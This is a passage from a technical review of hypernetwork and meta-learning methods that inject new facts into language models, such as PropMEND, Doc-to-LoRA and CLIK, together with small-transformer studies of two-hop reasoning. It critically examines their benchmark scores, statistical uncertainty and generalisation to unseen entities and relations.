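For one question, the model must name the capital of the country where Ruiz spent most of her adult life. The answer, Kuala Lumpur, isn't in the story. To reduce the loss, the hypernetwork has to turn a gradient from text about Malaysia into a weight change that makes "Kuala Lumpur" more probable.

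PropMEND also edits lower layers than MEND does. By default, MEND changes the feed-forward matrices in the last three layers of a GPT-style model. PropMEND changes roughly the upper half of the 28 layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the upper 12 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B.

Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdits, using 3,686 edits for meta-training and 500 others for testing. On efficacy questions that the model couldn't answer by copying, PropMEND scored 22.4%, the same as the in-context baseline. It did slightly better than the baseline on Compositionality I, where the new fact is the first hop (27.7% against 24.9%), but worse on logical generalisation (25.0% against 31.9%).

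Some of this gain may not depend on the injected fact. PropMEND also raised accuracy from 29.0% to 35.6% on relation-specificity questions, whose answers the edits should not affect. For example, learning that Prince has a new sibling gives the model no information about his mother. The weight changes probably carried something more general from meta-training, such as the expected answer format or facts often tested in RippleEdits. Researchers could measure this effect by injecting an unrelated fact before each question.

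### Seen and unseen countries

Controlled RippleEdit separates new entities from new relations, which RippleEdits doesn't do. Liu and colleagues started with 760 real entities and 48 relations, then kept those that a small Llama model answered most questions about correctly. The final set has 189 entities and 38 relations in seven categories: people, languages, countries, events, organisations, species and creative works.

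Each story follows one of 14 templates and links an invented person or company to three real entities from the same category. Each question asks for a property of one of these entities without naming the entity. The 4,000 training stories draw on 152 entities and 31 relations. The other 37 entities and 7 relations appear only in tests.

| Test set | Fact in the story | Property in the question | Questions |
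|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | A company was founded in Greece | Currency | 2,284 |
| Unseen entity | A company was founded in Portugal | Currency | 1,368 |
| Unseen relation | A company was founded in Greece | Religion with the most followers | 421 |
| Both unseen | A company was founded in Portugal | Religion with the most followers | 447 |

Liu and colleagues first gave the language model 500 practice questions about the dataset's entities and relations. The unedited Qwen model scored 87–91% on the matching specificity questions in every test set, so missing background knowledge can't explain large differences between the test sets.

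In this test, an unseen relation is always the one in the second hop. The stories use the same templates and the same relations, such as "founded in", in training and testing. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the editors handle an unfamiliar kind of injected fact, such as a diagnosis or a court ruling, or news articles written in ordinary prose.

### How far the scores fall

GPT-4o mini marked each answer from 0 to 10, with partial credit, and the table gives the average as a percentage.

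| Model | Method | In-domain | Unseen entity | Unseen relation | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Unedited | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| | In-context baseline | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| | PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Unedited | 8.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| | In-context baseline | 38.1 | 41.5 | 29.4 | 31.7 |
| | PropMEND | 76.7 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 18.3 |
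| Llama-3.2-3B | Unedited | 8.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| | In-context baseline | 66.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 52.5 |
| | PropMEND | 69.9 | 42.4 | 34.0 | 19.2 |

PropMEND's score falls by about half when either the entity or the relation was unseen in its training, and by about three quarters when both were. Harder questions explain only a little of this drop, so most of it must come from the limits of PropMEND's training. On Qwen, the in-context baseline scores less than five points lower with an unseen entity or relation, and 11 points lower with both. MEMIT, which has no meta-training, scored 16.0% in-domain and 16.1% on unseen entities.

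It still beat the other weight-changing methods on every test set. When both the entities and the relations were unseen, it scored 17.7% on Qwen, compared with 11.2% for continued pretraining and 9.6% for MEMIT. This improvement is small, and training a much larger hypernetwork on more stories barely changed the 17.7% score.

### Whether unseen relations are harder

Liu and colleagues observe that PropMEND tends to do better on unseen entities than on unseen relations, and suggest that the two differ in difficulty. The gap is 1.4 points on Qwen, 0.7 on Llama-3.2-1B and 8.4 on Llama-3.2-3B. If every question were an independent right-or-wrong trial, the standard error of the difference on the 3B model would be

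$$\sqrt{\frac{0.424\times0.576}{1368}+\frac{0.340\times0.660}{421}}\approx0.027,$$

or about 2.7 points. It is almost the same for the other two models. The gaps on Qwen and Llama-3.2-1B are therefore well within the noise, while the gap on Llama-3.2-3B is about three standard errors.

But the questions aren't independent, because all 421 unseen-relation questions use the same seven relations. If accuracy varies between relations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over seven relations has a standard error of $20/\sqrt7\approx7.6$ points, however many questions there are about each. If accuracy varies as much between the 37 unseen entities, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. The real variation could be smaller or larger, but the 8.4-point gap is much less certain than it would be if the questions were independent.

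The unedited models' scores also differ between test sets, so it is fairer to compare how much PropMEND added.

| Gain over the unedited model, in points | In-domain | Unseen entity | Unseen relation | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 56.0 | 27.9 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.4 | 28.1 | 25.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.8 | 35.5 | 25.9 | 12.7 |

The entity-relation gaps are now 5.1, 2.5 and 9.6 points. All three gaps are in the same direction, but they aren't independent confirmations because the three models were tested on questions about the same entities and relations.

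Measuring results as a share of the in-context gain can change which scores higher, unseen entities or unseen relations. On Qwen, PropMEND achieved 53% of that gain for unseen entities and 47% for unseen relations. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 82% and 125%, because the small model had trouble with unseen-relation questions even when the story was in its prompt.

Another problem is that some of the held-out relations closely resemble relations in the training set. The hypernetwork was trained on which writing system a language uses and tested on the name of the language's alphabet or script. It was also trained on where organisations were established and tested on where they have their headquarters, which is often the same place.

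Whether a script counts as a new relation could make a large difference to the average. Liu and colleagues sampled stories roughly in proportion to the number of entities in each category, so about 60 of the 421 questions should concern scripts. In the extreme case where PropMEND answered all of those correctly on Qwen, its score on the rest would be about 22%, compared with 33.3% overall.

Unseen entities have the same problem. The giant panda is held out, but "panda" is in the training set. Portugal, Italy and the Netherlands are held out, but several training countries also use the euro. A hypernetwork that links European countries with the euro could get the currency questions right without helping the model look up anything about Portugal. It couldn't guess Portugal's calling code this way, so separate scores for each relation would help distinguish guessing from lookup.

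The categories also differ, since the unseen-relation set has no questions about people. The data show that unseen entities and unseen relations both lower efficacy, but not which lowers it more.

When both the entities and the relations are unseen, PropMEND's gain seems to shrink by more than the two separate losses would predict. On Qwen, it keeps 50% of its in-domain gain with unseen entities and 41% with unseen relations. Multiplying these gives about 20%, or 11.4 points, but the actual gain with both unseen is 8.6 points. The actual gain is also a few points below the corresponding estimate on both Llama models.

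### What the training questions contribute

Liu and colleagues tested their design choices on a smaller version of PropMEND that edits only layers 18 to 22 of Qwen.

| Version | In-domain | Unseen entity | Unseen relation | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation questions in the outer loop | 56.7 | 30.6 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| Paraphrases in the outer loop | 10.6 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| Inner loss on answer tokens only | 42.5 | 30.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
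| Edits to the top five layers instead | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 9.9 |

Training the editor on paraphrases instead of propagation questions removed nearly all the benefit, leaving the in-domain score less than three points above the unedited model's 8.0%. The score for Llama-3.2-1B also fell, from 60.8% to 12.4%. An editor trained to handle rewordings therefore doesn't also learn propagation.

Training on every token of the story helped most in-domain. With an unseen entity, training on the answer tokens alone did about as well (30.0% against 30.6%) and damaged specificity less. Perhaps the extra tokens mainly help the hypernetwork recognise familiar kinds of story.

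It is less clear what the hypernetwork learns from the propagation questions. The training entities and relations can form only 687 pairs, such as Kenya and its capital. At the in-domain test set's rate of about 4.6 questions per story, the 4,000 training stories would contain roughly 18,000 questions, or about 27 for each pair. The hypernetwork therefore had many chances to learn that a story about Kenya should make "Nairobi" more probable. If it did learn this, it would be supplying the second fact itself rather than helping the language model connect the new fact to facts it already stores.

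Two results fit this explanation. Llama-3.2-1B scored 76.7% in-domain with PropMEND but only 38.1% with the story in its prompt. In-domain specificity also rose on all three models, for example from 91.2% to 93.6% on Qwen, so the edits improved answers that the model should have given anyway. Neither result is conclusive, because training could also have taught the hypernetwork to make facts the model already knew easier to retrieve. However, the hypernetwork can't have learned Portugal's capital from the training questions, so the 34.7% on unseen entities is a better measure of propagation than the 64.0% in-domain.

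PropMEND also had a specificity cost outside its training entities and relations.

| Change in specificity, in points | In-domain | Unseen entity | Unseen relation | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | +2.4 | −6.9 | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | −12.7 | −10.2 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.8 | −3.2 | +0.8 | −4.2 |

After an edit about a company founded in Portugal, the small Llama model was more likely to get questions about Portugal itself wrong. This resembles the mistake about Mexico's vice president that Mitchell and colleagues found with MEND. The training loss protects predictions on unrelated text, but that may do little to protect answers about an entity that the story mentions. Putting the story in the prompt also lowers Qwen's specificity on unseen entities, by 3.0 points, but PropMEND lowers it by more than twice as much.

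Liu and colleagues tested only one injected story at a time, so it is unknown how PropMEND would handle hundreds of edits to the same model. The tests also used only short answers, and preliminary trials suggested that PropMEND tends to make longer answers worse. Liu and colleagues list another limit, that the hypernetwork is as large as the edited model. This seems to describe the enlarged version, since the standard one for Qwen has 163 million weights, about a tenth as many as the model.

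Once trained, PropMEND took 102 seconds longer to inject facts and answer questions for 50 examples than the unedited Qwen took to run, while continued pretraining took 1,442 seconds longer. Meta-training typically took about ten hours.

### Meta-training the language model instead

A hypernetwork isn't the only thing that can learn from practice injections. A Japanese group led by Taichi Shiba, 芝, 磯沼 and colleagues (2026), in *言語モデルにおける知識の連鎖的編集を促すメタ学習手法*, meta-trained the language model itself, so that ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact would spread further. Their method looks for starting weights $\theta$ that minimise

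$$\mathbb E\big[L_{\text{question}}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{fact}}(\theta)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The inner part fine-tunes the model on the fact, and the outer loss tests it on a propagation question. In practice, they take ten inner steps instead of one. They then compute the gradient of the outer loss at the fine-tuned weights and apply it directly to the starting weights. This approximation avoids second derivatives, which would take too much memory in a large model.

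Meta-training used 4,000 items from Controlled RippleEdit, and the held-out test covered new entities and relations, including a question about Portugal's main religion. On Llama-3-8B, held-out accuracy depended heavily on which weights were meta-trained. Meta-training the feed-forward parts of all layers gave 71.6% accuracy in-domain but only 6.3% on the held-out test, while meta-training layer 9 alone gave 47.1% on the held-out test.

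芝 and colleagues suggest that changing every layer overfits the training data, while changing one layer preserves more of the model's existing knowledge. The 71.6% and 6.3% figures raise the same concern as PropMEND's in-domain scores, because a model that can change all its feed-forward layers has enough capacity to memorise which answers go with Greece.

Much of the improvement came from meta-training, since ordinary fine-tuning of layer 9 scored 17.4% on the held-out test. ROME scored 12.9%. The researchers chose layer 9 because it did best on this same test, so 47.1% is probably too optimistic. That score also isn't comparable with PropMEND's 17.7%, because the language model is much larger and the scoring counts as correct any output that contains the right answer within ten tokens.

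Their test on 213 MQuAKE questions with an edited first hop is a better check because it played no part in choosing the layer. The meta-trained model scored 73.2%, compared with 36.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 50.2% for ROME. In one example, the edit makes Joe Biden a citizen of Vietnam, and the model must name the official language of his country. The training data in Controlled RippleEdit already includes Vietnam and a question about each country's most spoken language. The test therefore shows that the training carries over to new subjects and wording, but it doesn't isolate unseen entities or relations.

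On MQuAKE as a whole, which includes longer chains and edits to later hops, the score was 49.2%, compared with 52.4% for CaKE, which trains on generated reasoning questions for each edit. The researchers suspect that training only with new facts as the first hop limited the model to that pattern. They report no specificity scores, which matters because meta-training changes the model before anyone injects a fact.

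The best layers were fairly low in every model tested, such as layer 7 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 5 in Llama-3.2-1B. This may be because a fact stored too high in the network becomes available too late for the second hop. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found that inserting a representation of the correct bridge entity while Qwen2.5-7B processed a question helped the second hop in layers 2 to 10 but failed in late layers.

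The depth of the edit may contribute to PropMEND's weakness on unseen cases, since its edits to Qwen begin around layer 14, but it can't be the whole explanation. On Llama-3.2-1B, PropMEND edits layers 4 to 15, yet it scored 18.3% with both entity and relation unseen, the same as a version limited to layers 10 to 12. Reaching lower layers raised its score on unseen relations from 28.4% to 34.5% but didn't help on unseen entities.

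### Injection without practice questions

An editor can also avoid the problem of unseen training cases by having no meta-training. LEGIBLE, the method in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tunes the model on the new fact and adds a loss that targets the bridge entity:

$$\frac{\lVert h(\text{description})-e(\text{entity})\rVert^2}{\lVert e(\text{entity})\rVert^2}.$$

For Adam Jacobson, the description could be "Adam Jacobson's country of birth", and $h$ is the edited model's internal state at the end of that description. The target $e$ is the original model's state at the same layer after reading "This is about the United States". Training moves $h$ towards $e$, so that the description has nearly the same effect on later layers as the country's name. A further term keeps the states for other people's countries close to what they were.

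LEGIBLE wasn't trained on questions about currencies, capitals or religions, so it can't have learned their answers from practice. On Controlled RippleEdit with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy from 8% to 34% on the in-domain questions and from 4% to 21% on the out-of-distribution ones. The out-of-distribution questions may just be harder for the model. The split was designed for editors like PropMEND, so missing meta-training can't explain LEGIBLE's lower score on them.

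The second result comes from a small sample. Sixteen questions changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, which implies about 90 questions in total. LEGIBLE also needs the subject, relation and object of each fact to write its descriptions, whereas PropMEND can work directly from the text of a story.

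## Whether larger hypernetworks and more training close the gap

PropMEND may have done poorly on unseen entities and relations because its hypernetwork was too small or had too few practice stories. Liu and colleagues increased both. The standard version shares one hypernetwork among all weight matrices of the same shape, while the larger version has a separate one for each matrix. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this raised the hypernetwork's total size from 163 million weights to 3.4 billion, over twice the size of the model it edits.

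| Model | Hypernetwork | Training stories | In-domain | Unseen entity | Unseen relation | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 163 million | 4,000 | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| | 3.4 billion | 30,000 | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 159 million | 4,000 | 76.7 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 18.3 |
| | 2.8 billion | 30,000 | 97.8 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 20.9 |

The larger version answered almost all the in-domain questions correctly and gained 7 to 10 points when only the entity or only the relation was unseen. When both were unseen, it gained 0.1 points on Qwen and 2.6 on Llama. With 447 questions, each of those scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the gain on Llama could be due to chance.

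On Qwen, PropMEND now handles unseen entities and unseen relations almost equally well, achieving 67% of the in-context baseline's gain over the unedited model in both cases. It achieves only 20% when both are unseen. The small advantage for unseen entities in the earlier results therefore looks less like a general rule.

The in-domain score of 98.5% is suspiciously high, given that the same model scores 63.1% with the story in its prompt. After the edit, Qwen also does slightly better on two-hop questions than on the matching specificity questions (96.0%). For example, it is more reliable on the currency of "the country where the company was founded" than on the currency of Greece. If the model were retrieving the second fact from its own knowledge, the two-hop question should be at least as hard. Some edits must therefore supply the second fact themselves, which means the hypernetwork has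 memorised answers.

The extra stories use the same 152 entities and 31 relations as before, so the hypernetwork would see each pair, such as Greece and its currency, about 200 times instead of 27. More training therefore meant more repetition, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with 5,000 entities or 500 relations. It also can't separate the effect of hypernetwork size from that of data, because Liu and colleagues didn't vary them independently.

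The larger version caused less damage in most cases. On unseen entities, Qwen's specificity rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, close to the unedited model's 89.9%. When both the entities and the relations were unseen, it fell from 85.8% to 84.0%.

### Scaling laws on MegaWikiQA

In July 2026, Dhankhar and colleagues published a study using a far more varied dataset, MegaWikiQA, which comes from a part of Wikidata with 4.6 million entities, 822 relations and 22 million triplets. A program starts from one triplet and follows random links to build a path of one to four triplets, then uses fixed templates to turn the path into a question. One path runs from Marie Curie to France, then to its head of government, François Bayrou, and then to his birthplace. It becomes a question about where the head of government of Curie's country was born.

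They sorted the questions into 39 domains and trained on 1.25 million questions from 36 of them. The out-of-distribution tests used the other three domains (philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering). These tests contain 10,000 questions in their original wording, 10,000 reworded by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 with four answer options.

For each training question, the hypernetwork reads four facts written as sentences. One comes from the question's path, and the other three are random. The hypernetwork averages its internal states over all the tokens to get a single vector $h$. For each linear layer in the upper half of the target model, it then computes a LoRA adapter of rank 4:

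$$A=\tanh(W_Ah),\qquad B=\tanh(W_Bh),\qquad \Delta W=0.02\,BA,$$

after reshaping the two outputs into matrices. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork, to make the correct answer more probable.

The researchers repeated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights as targets. They compared the results with LoRA fine-tuning of the same models and, up to 7 billion weights, with full fine-tuning. In each case they fitted the loss $L$ to a power law in the target's size $T$,

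$$L=a\,T^{\,b}.$$

A more negative exponent $b$ means that the loss falls faster as the target model grows.

| Training method | Training domains | Held-out domains | Held-out, reworded | Held-out, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 | −0.171 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.250 | −0.151 | −0.083 | −0.119 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.249 | −0.183 | −0.069 | −0.101 |

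Doubling the target model's size multiplies the loss by $2^b$. For the hypernetwork, this cuts the loss by about 12% on held-out questions in the original wording ($2^{-0.184}\approx0.88$) and about 7% on reworded ones ($2^{-0.107}\approx0.93$). On reworded questions, the loss falls by about 6% for LoRA and 5% for full fine-tuning. At the hypernetwork's rate, halving the loss on reworded questions would take a target model about 650 times as large, far outside the range tested.

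Enlarging the hypernetwork helped less. Doubling its width or depth lowered the loss on reworded questions by about 3%. Dhankhar and colleagues therefore recommend using extra computation on the target model. Their comparison slightly favours that advice, though, because a larger target also needs a larger hypernetwork to fill its bigger matrices. The hypernetwork grew from 310 million weights for the smallest target to 2.8 billion for the largest.

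The exponents describe how fast the loss falls, not how low it is. On the training domains, the fitted curves give a loss of about 0.61 for the hypernetwork at 1.5 billion weights, compared with 0.56 for LoRA and 0.47 for full fine-tuning. The hypernetwork's slopes are steeper on held-out domains, but the difference from full fine-tuning is only 0.001 on the test with the original wording, and the clearer differences on the other two tests are based on four or five model sizes for each method.

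### What the hypernetwork receives at test time

How much these results show about injection depends on what the hypernetwork reads before a test question, and Dhankhar and colleagues describe this in two incompatible ways. In the abstract they refer to one fixed adapter, and in the introduction they rule out any access to the body of facts during testing. Elsewhere they describe generating adapters from injected facts at inference time, and in their equations the adapter depends on the four input facts. They don't specify which facts, if any, accompany a test question.

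Suppose each test question comes with four facts, as in training. For a one-hop question, the relevant fact contains the answer. For a two-hop question, a randomly chosen fact from the path contains it half the time, and so on up to four hops. If the hop counts are equally common, the hypernetwork receives the answer for

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)\approx52\%$$

of the questions. The fine-tuned models receive nothing comparable, so the comparison would be unfair to them.

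If one fixed adapter serves all the questions, the tested facts were never injected, because no test triplet appears in the training set. The score then measures how well training helps the target model recall what it learned in pretraining and express it in the expected format. The same is true of the fine-tuned models' scores under either reading.

Two results are odd if the hypernetwork did receive relevant facts. Its loss on the training domains is higher than that of LoRA, which had no such help. Its loss also fell by roughly 23% on the fitted curve as the researchers raised the number of facts per question from 2 to 52, even though the added facts are random and should make the relevant one harder to find. Perhaps the hypernetwork benefits from seeing more of the facts during training, or just from the almost fourteenfold increase in computation.

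Dhankhar and colleagues show that hypernetworks' loss on new domains falls predictably with scale. They conclude that hypernetworks can generalise reliably to unseen entities and relations as they grow, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The claim about entities is plausible, because their dataset statistics list no shared entities between training and test. But they held out domains rather than relations, so a relation such as "place of birth" could appear in both. The three held-out domains were also relatively easy, since the unmodified model was about 4.8% more accurate on them than on the average training domain.

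The study reports loss, not accuracy, so its curves don't show how many answers are right. It also pools questions with one to four hops, so any improvement could come entirely from one-hop questions. Its task also differs from PropMEND's, which was to connect a new fact to older ones.

### From a document to an adapter in one pass

A hypernetwork can also work on whole documents. It reads a document once and outputs an adapter, which the language model then uses to answer questions without the document in its prompt.

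Doc-to-LoRA, the system that Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, introduced, first runs the document through the frozen language model and collects the internal states at every layer. A fixed number $r$ of learned query vectors then extract information from these states by attention, so a document of any length produces $r$ vectors per layer. Each vector becomes one pair $(a_i,b_i)$, and together the pairs make up the adapter:

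$$\Delta W\,x=\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot x)\,b_i.$$

This has the same form as a MEND edit, but with one pair for each query vector instead of one for each token. The system processes a long document up to 8,000 tokens at a time and adds the resulting pairs together, so longer documents produce larger adapters.

Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork by context distillation, with the adapted model as the student. The training set had about 3.2 million passages, mostly from educational web pages, with ten generated questions for each web passage. Training took about five days on eight H200 processors. The trained hypernetwork could then make an adapter in less than a second, while distilling a single long document with 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes.

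*Internalizer* uses a similar design but trains the hypernetwork to reproduce the document word for word. To reduce the compute needed for a target model with 284 billion weights, its developers first trained most of the hypernetwork on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights each. They then added thin input and output layers to fit the large model. In a small test on 64-token documents, hypernetworks prepared this way exceeded 90% token accuracy, while one trained from scratch on the large model stayed below 75% after the same number of steps.

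*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind MQuAKE), presents CLIK, which also reads the document with the frozen model and trains by context distillation. Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's part of the adapter separately, whereas CLIK divides the whole adapter into blocks that exchange information by attention, within and between layers, while drawing on the document. *SHINE* (2026) appends learned memory tokens to the document, and a second network turns the internal states of those tokens into the adapter.

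### Multi-hop questions and unfamiliar material

Charakorn and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, with an adapter generated by Doc-to-LoRA, reached 85.7% of its in-context baseline on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-hop questions that link facts from Wikipedia articles. But that baseline had a word-overlap score of only 0.34 out of 1. The documents ran to 32,000 tokens, four times what Gemma can read at once, so the researchers had to cut them short. The model could also have answered some of the questions without any document. On two other sets of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached only about half of the baseline.

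Zhong and colleagues made the comparison more even by retraining Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on the same data as CLIK and having all three generate adapters of the same size for Qwen3-4B. The first three columns below show word overlap with the correct answer on multi-hop questions. The last shows accuracy on questions on passages about fictional entities.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | Fictional entities |
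|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 20.7 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 1.3% |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 15.3 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 44.9% |
| SHINE | 22.2 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 54.6% |
| CLIK | 28.7 | 12.1 | 29.2 | 67.4% |
| In-context baseline | 65.2 | 24.5 | 47.5 | 91.4% |

On the fictional entities, CLIK achieved 73% of the gain from putting the passage in the prompt. The unmodified model could answer almost none of these questions, so this is good evidence that the adapters carry new information about unseen entities. The answers seem to be stated in the passage, though, so the questions test recall more than propagation.

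On the multi-hop questions, CLIK achieved between 18% and 43% of the in-context gain. Doc-to-LoRA did no better than the unmodified model, partly because scoring by word overlap penalises long answers. On SQuAD, whose questions need only one fact, Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained nearly as many of the correct words as CLIK's, but those words made up only about 20% of its answers, compared with 39% for CLIK.

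Even CLIK's multi-hop questions test an easier kind of combination than the Adam Jacobson questions. The document contains all the facts a question needs, so the hypernetwork receives them together and could store their connection directly. Balesni and colleagues' models also answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts were in the same document. An Adam Jacobson question, such as what currency his native country uses, requires the adapter to work with a fact stored elsewhere in the model.

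Zhong and colleagues also tested passages that contradict well-known facts, for example by changing the location of a famous landmark. With CLIK's adapter, the model followed the passage in 56.1% of cases and gave the older answer in 32.4%. With the passage in the prompt instead, it followed the passage in 84.7% of cases. With Doc-to-LoRA's adapter, it gave the older answer more than half the time. All three systems did better on new facts about fictional entities than on facts that conflict with old ones.

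*Internalizer* has no question-answering test, but it does test an unfamiliar kind of document. After training on text from PDF files, the adapters raised token accuracy by 25.9 points on new PDF documents and by 17.3 points on books. However, they failed on documents longer than those in training. At twice the maximum training length, the adapters gave almost no benefit on books, and at four times the maximum, accuracy was 22.0%, compared with 59.2% for the unmodified model. In an artificial task, Doc-to-LoRA worked on texts more than a hundred times as long as its training examples, but it only had to store one four-digit number, which is much less demanding than storing a whole book chapter.

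An adapter can also interfere with unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA the sentence "You are a useful assistant" instead of the passage and then asked SQuAD questions. The word-overlap score fell from 0.201 without an adapter to 0.096 with one. They suggest that the hypernetwork has learned to treat every question as being about the document, since all its training questions were. The damage was much smaller in Zhong and colleagues' test of general knowledge, where all three systems kept at least 95% of the unmodified model's accuracy.

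### Size, design and variety

*SHINE* reports no sign that its capacity was saturating after pretraining on 6 billion tokens, which suggests that a larger system would do better. Zhong and colleagues partly confirm this. In their experiments, doubling the SHINE hypernetwork to 1 billion weights raised its average score over six question sets from 21.2 to 25.3. Doubling CLIK from 0.51 to 1.01 billion weights raised its average from 23.7 to 30.0, while the in-context baseline scored 50.4. Unlike the PropMEND experiment, these comparisons isolate the effect of size (and the extra computation that comes with it), because the training data and number of steps are fixed. CLIK would need three or four more doublings to reach the baseline if each added as much as the last, but gains from scale usually shrink.

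The design of the hypernetwork mattered more than its size. When Zhong and colleagues stopped CLIK's blocks from exchanging information but kept the number of weights about the same, the average score fell from 30.0 to 11.4, and the HotpotQA score fell from 28.7 to 10.8. A half-sized version that kept the exchange had twice the average score of the full-sized version without it.

Shrinking the adapter also hurts performance on multi-hop questions more than on simple ones. A version of CLIK that generates 1.5 million adapter parameters per document instead of 21 million lost 2.1 points on SQuAD, but 4.7 on HotpotQA and 5.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

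The strongest evidence for more varied training is that CLIK scored 46.3 on SQuAD after training on general educational web pages, but only 20.9 after training on SQuAD's own passages and questions. Adding the training data from SQuAD and two similar datasets to the web pages raised CLIK's average score on those three datasets only from 36.7 to 37.6. The web pages offer more text as well as more varied text, so it isn't clear how much the amount and the variety each contributed. PropMEND has so far been trained on more text, but not on more varied text. Training it on many more relations, while keeping its size and the number of stories fixed, would show whether variety helps when both the entity and the relation are unseen.

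## Small transformers trained from scratch: where the second hop fails

Several groups train small transformers from scratch on invented symbols so that they know exactly which facts a model has combined in training and which it has only learned individually. Each entity and relation is a single token, a fact is three tokens, and a two-hop question is a starting entity followed by two relations. The facts learned only individually are the closest counterpart to injected facts.

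### Generalisation long after memorisation

Most of these studies follow the design that Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and linked each entity to others through 20 randomly chosen relations, giving 40,000 facts. One fact might stand for "Barack's wife is Michelle" and another for "Michelle was born in 1964". The two-hop question asks when Barack's wife was born.

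The researchers randomly split the facts into practised facts (95%) and isolated facts (5%). They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on all the individual facts, but every two-hop question in the training data combined two practised facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had not exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Generalisation that comes long after a model has memorised its training data is known as grokking. But accuracy on questions that combined two isolated facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

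Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. If training includes $N$ practised facts and $\phi N$ two-hop questions, a model that memorises everything stores $N+\phi N$ items, while a model that looks up the two facts in turn stores at most $2N$. With $N=38{,}000$ and $\phi=7.2$, that is about 312,000 items against at most 76,000. The model memorises first, but weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller during training, favours the solution that stores less. As this account predicts, generalisation came sooner with stronger weight decay and with a larger $\phi$. At $\phi=18$, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

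The factor of two in $2N$ also explains why isolated facts fail. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve Michelle and the upper layers then retrieve her birth year, 1964. A copy of the birth-year fact in the lower layers is enough to answer the one-hop question of when Michelle was born. A second copy in the upper layers helps during training only if the fact is used as a second hop, and isolated facts never are.

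Results from a different task support this. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. The model can look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so it needs no second copy of the facts. It did learn to use isolated facts on this task.

### Which hop fails

Wang and colleagues only paired isolated facts with each other. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) also paired each isolated fact with a practised one. After the model had learned to combine practised facts, it slowly learned to use an isolated fact as the first hop, but never as the second. They then removed only the training questions that used certain practised facts as the second hop. The model could still use those facts as the first hop, but it failed whenever they came second.

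*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with an eight-layer model and four sets of test questions. Training covered all 40,000 facts and 273,600 combinations of practised facts, and ran for 3.5 million steps. The model reached 100% accuracy on new combinations of practised facts and over 80% when only the first fact was isolated. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near zero, whether or not the first was practised.

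A question about the currency of Adam Jacobson's native country is the favourable case for injection. His birthplace is a new fact, but it is used in the first hop, and the model has probably used the older fact about the dollar as a second hop many times. Balesni and colleagues' questions about Russ and Hay are the unfavourable case, because both facts were new. Large models had some success in the first case and none in the second, which fits this pattern.

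### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues first examined the trained model with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate states to show which token each state would predict. The bridge entity was highly probable by layer 5 at the position of the first relation, while the final answer became more probable only after layer 5, at the position of the second relation. So the model does the first look-up in the earlier layers and the second in the later ones.

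They then checked whether the model represents the bridge entity the same way in different contexts. In a two-hop question that passes through Michelle, they replaced the layer-5 state for Michelle with one from a different fact that also leads to Michelle. If the model still gave the right answer, the two states were interchangeable. Early in training, the states mostly weren't interchangeable. States from practised facts became interchangeable first, just as the model began to answer new combinations of practised facts. States from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on questions whose first fact was isolated. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model does use the state.

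This test is more informative than the logit lens alone. Ye and colleagues could already read the correct bridge entity from 92% of the states for practised facts while the model was still memorising, so the upper layers can't necessarily use a readable state.

For the second hop, Zhang and colleagues compared what the upper layers do in single and two-hop questions. They fitted a matrix $A$ such that

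$$h^{(8)}\approx A\,h^{(5)},$$

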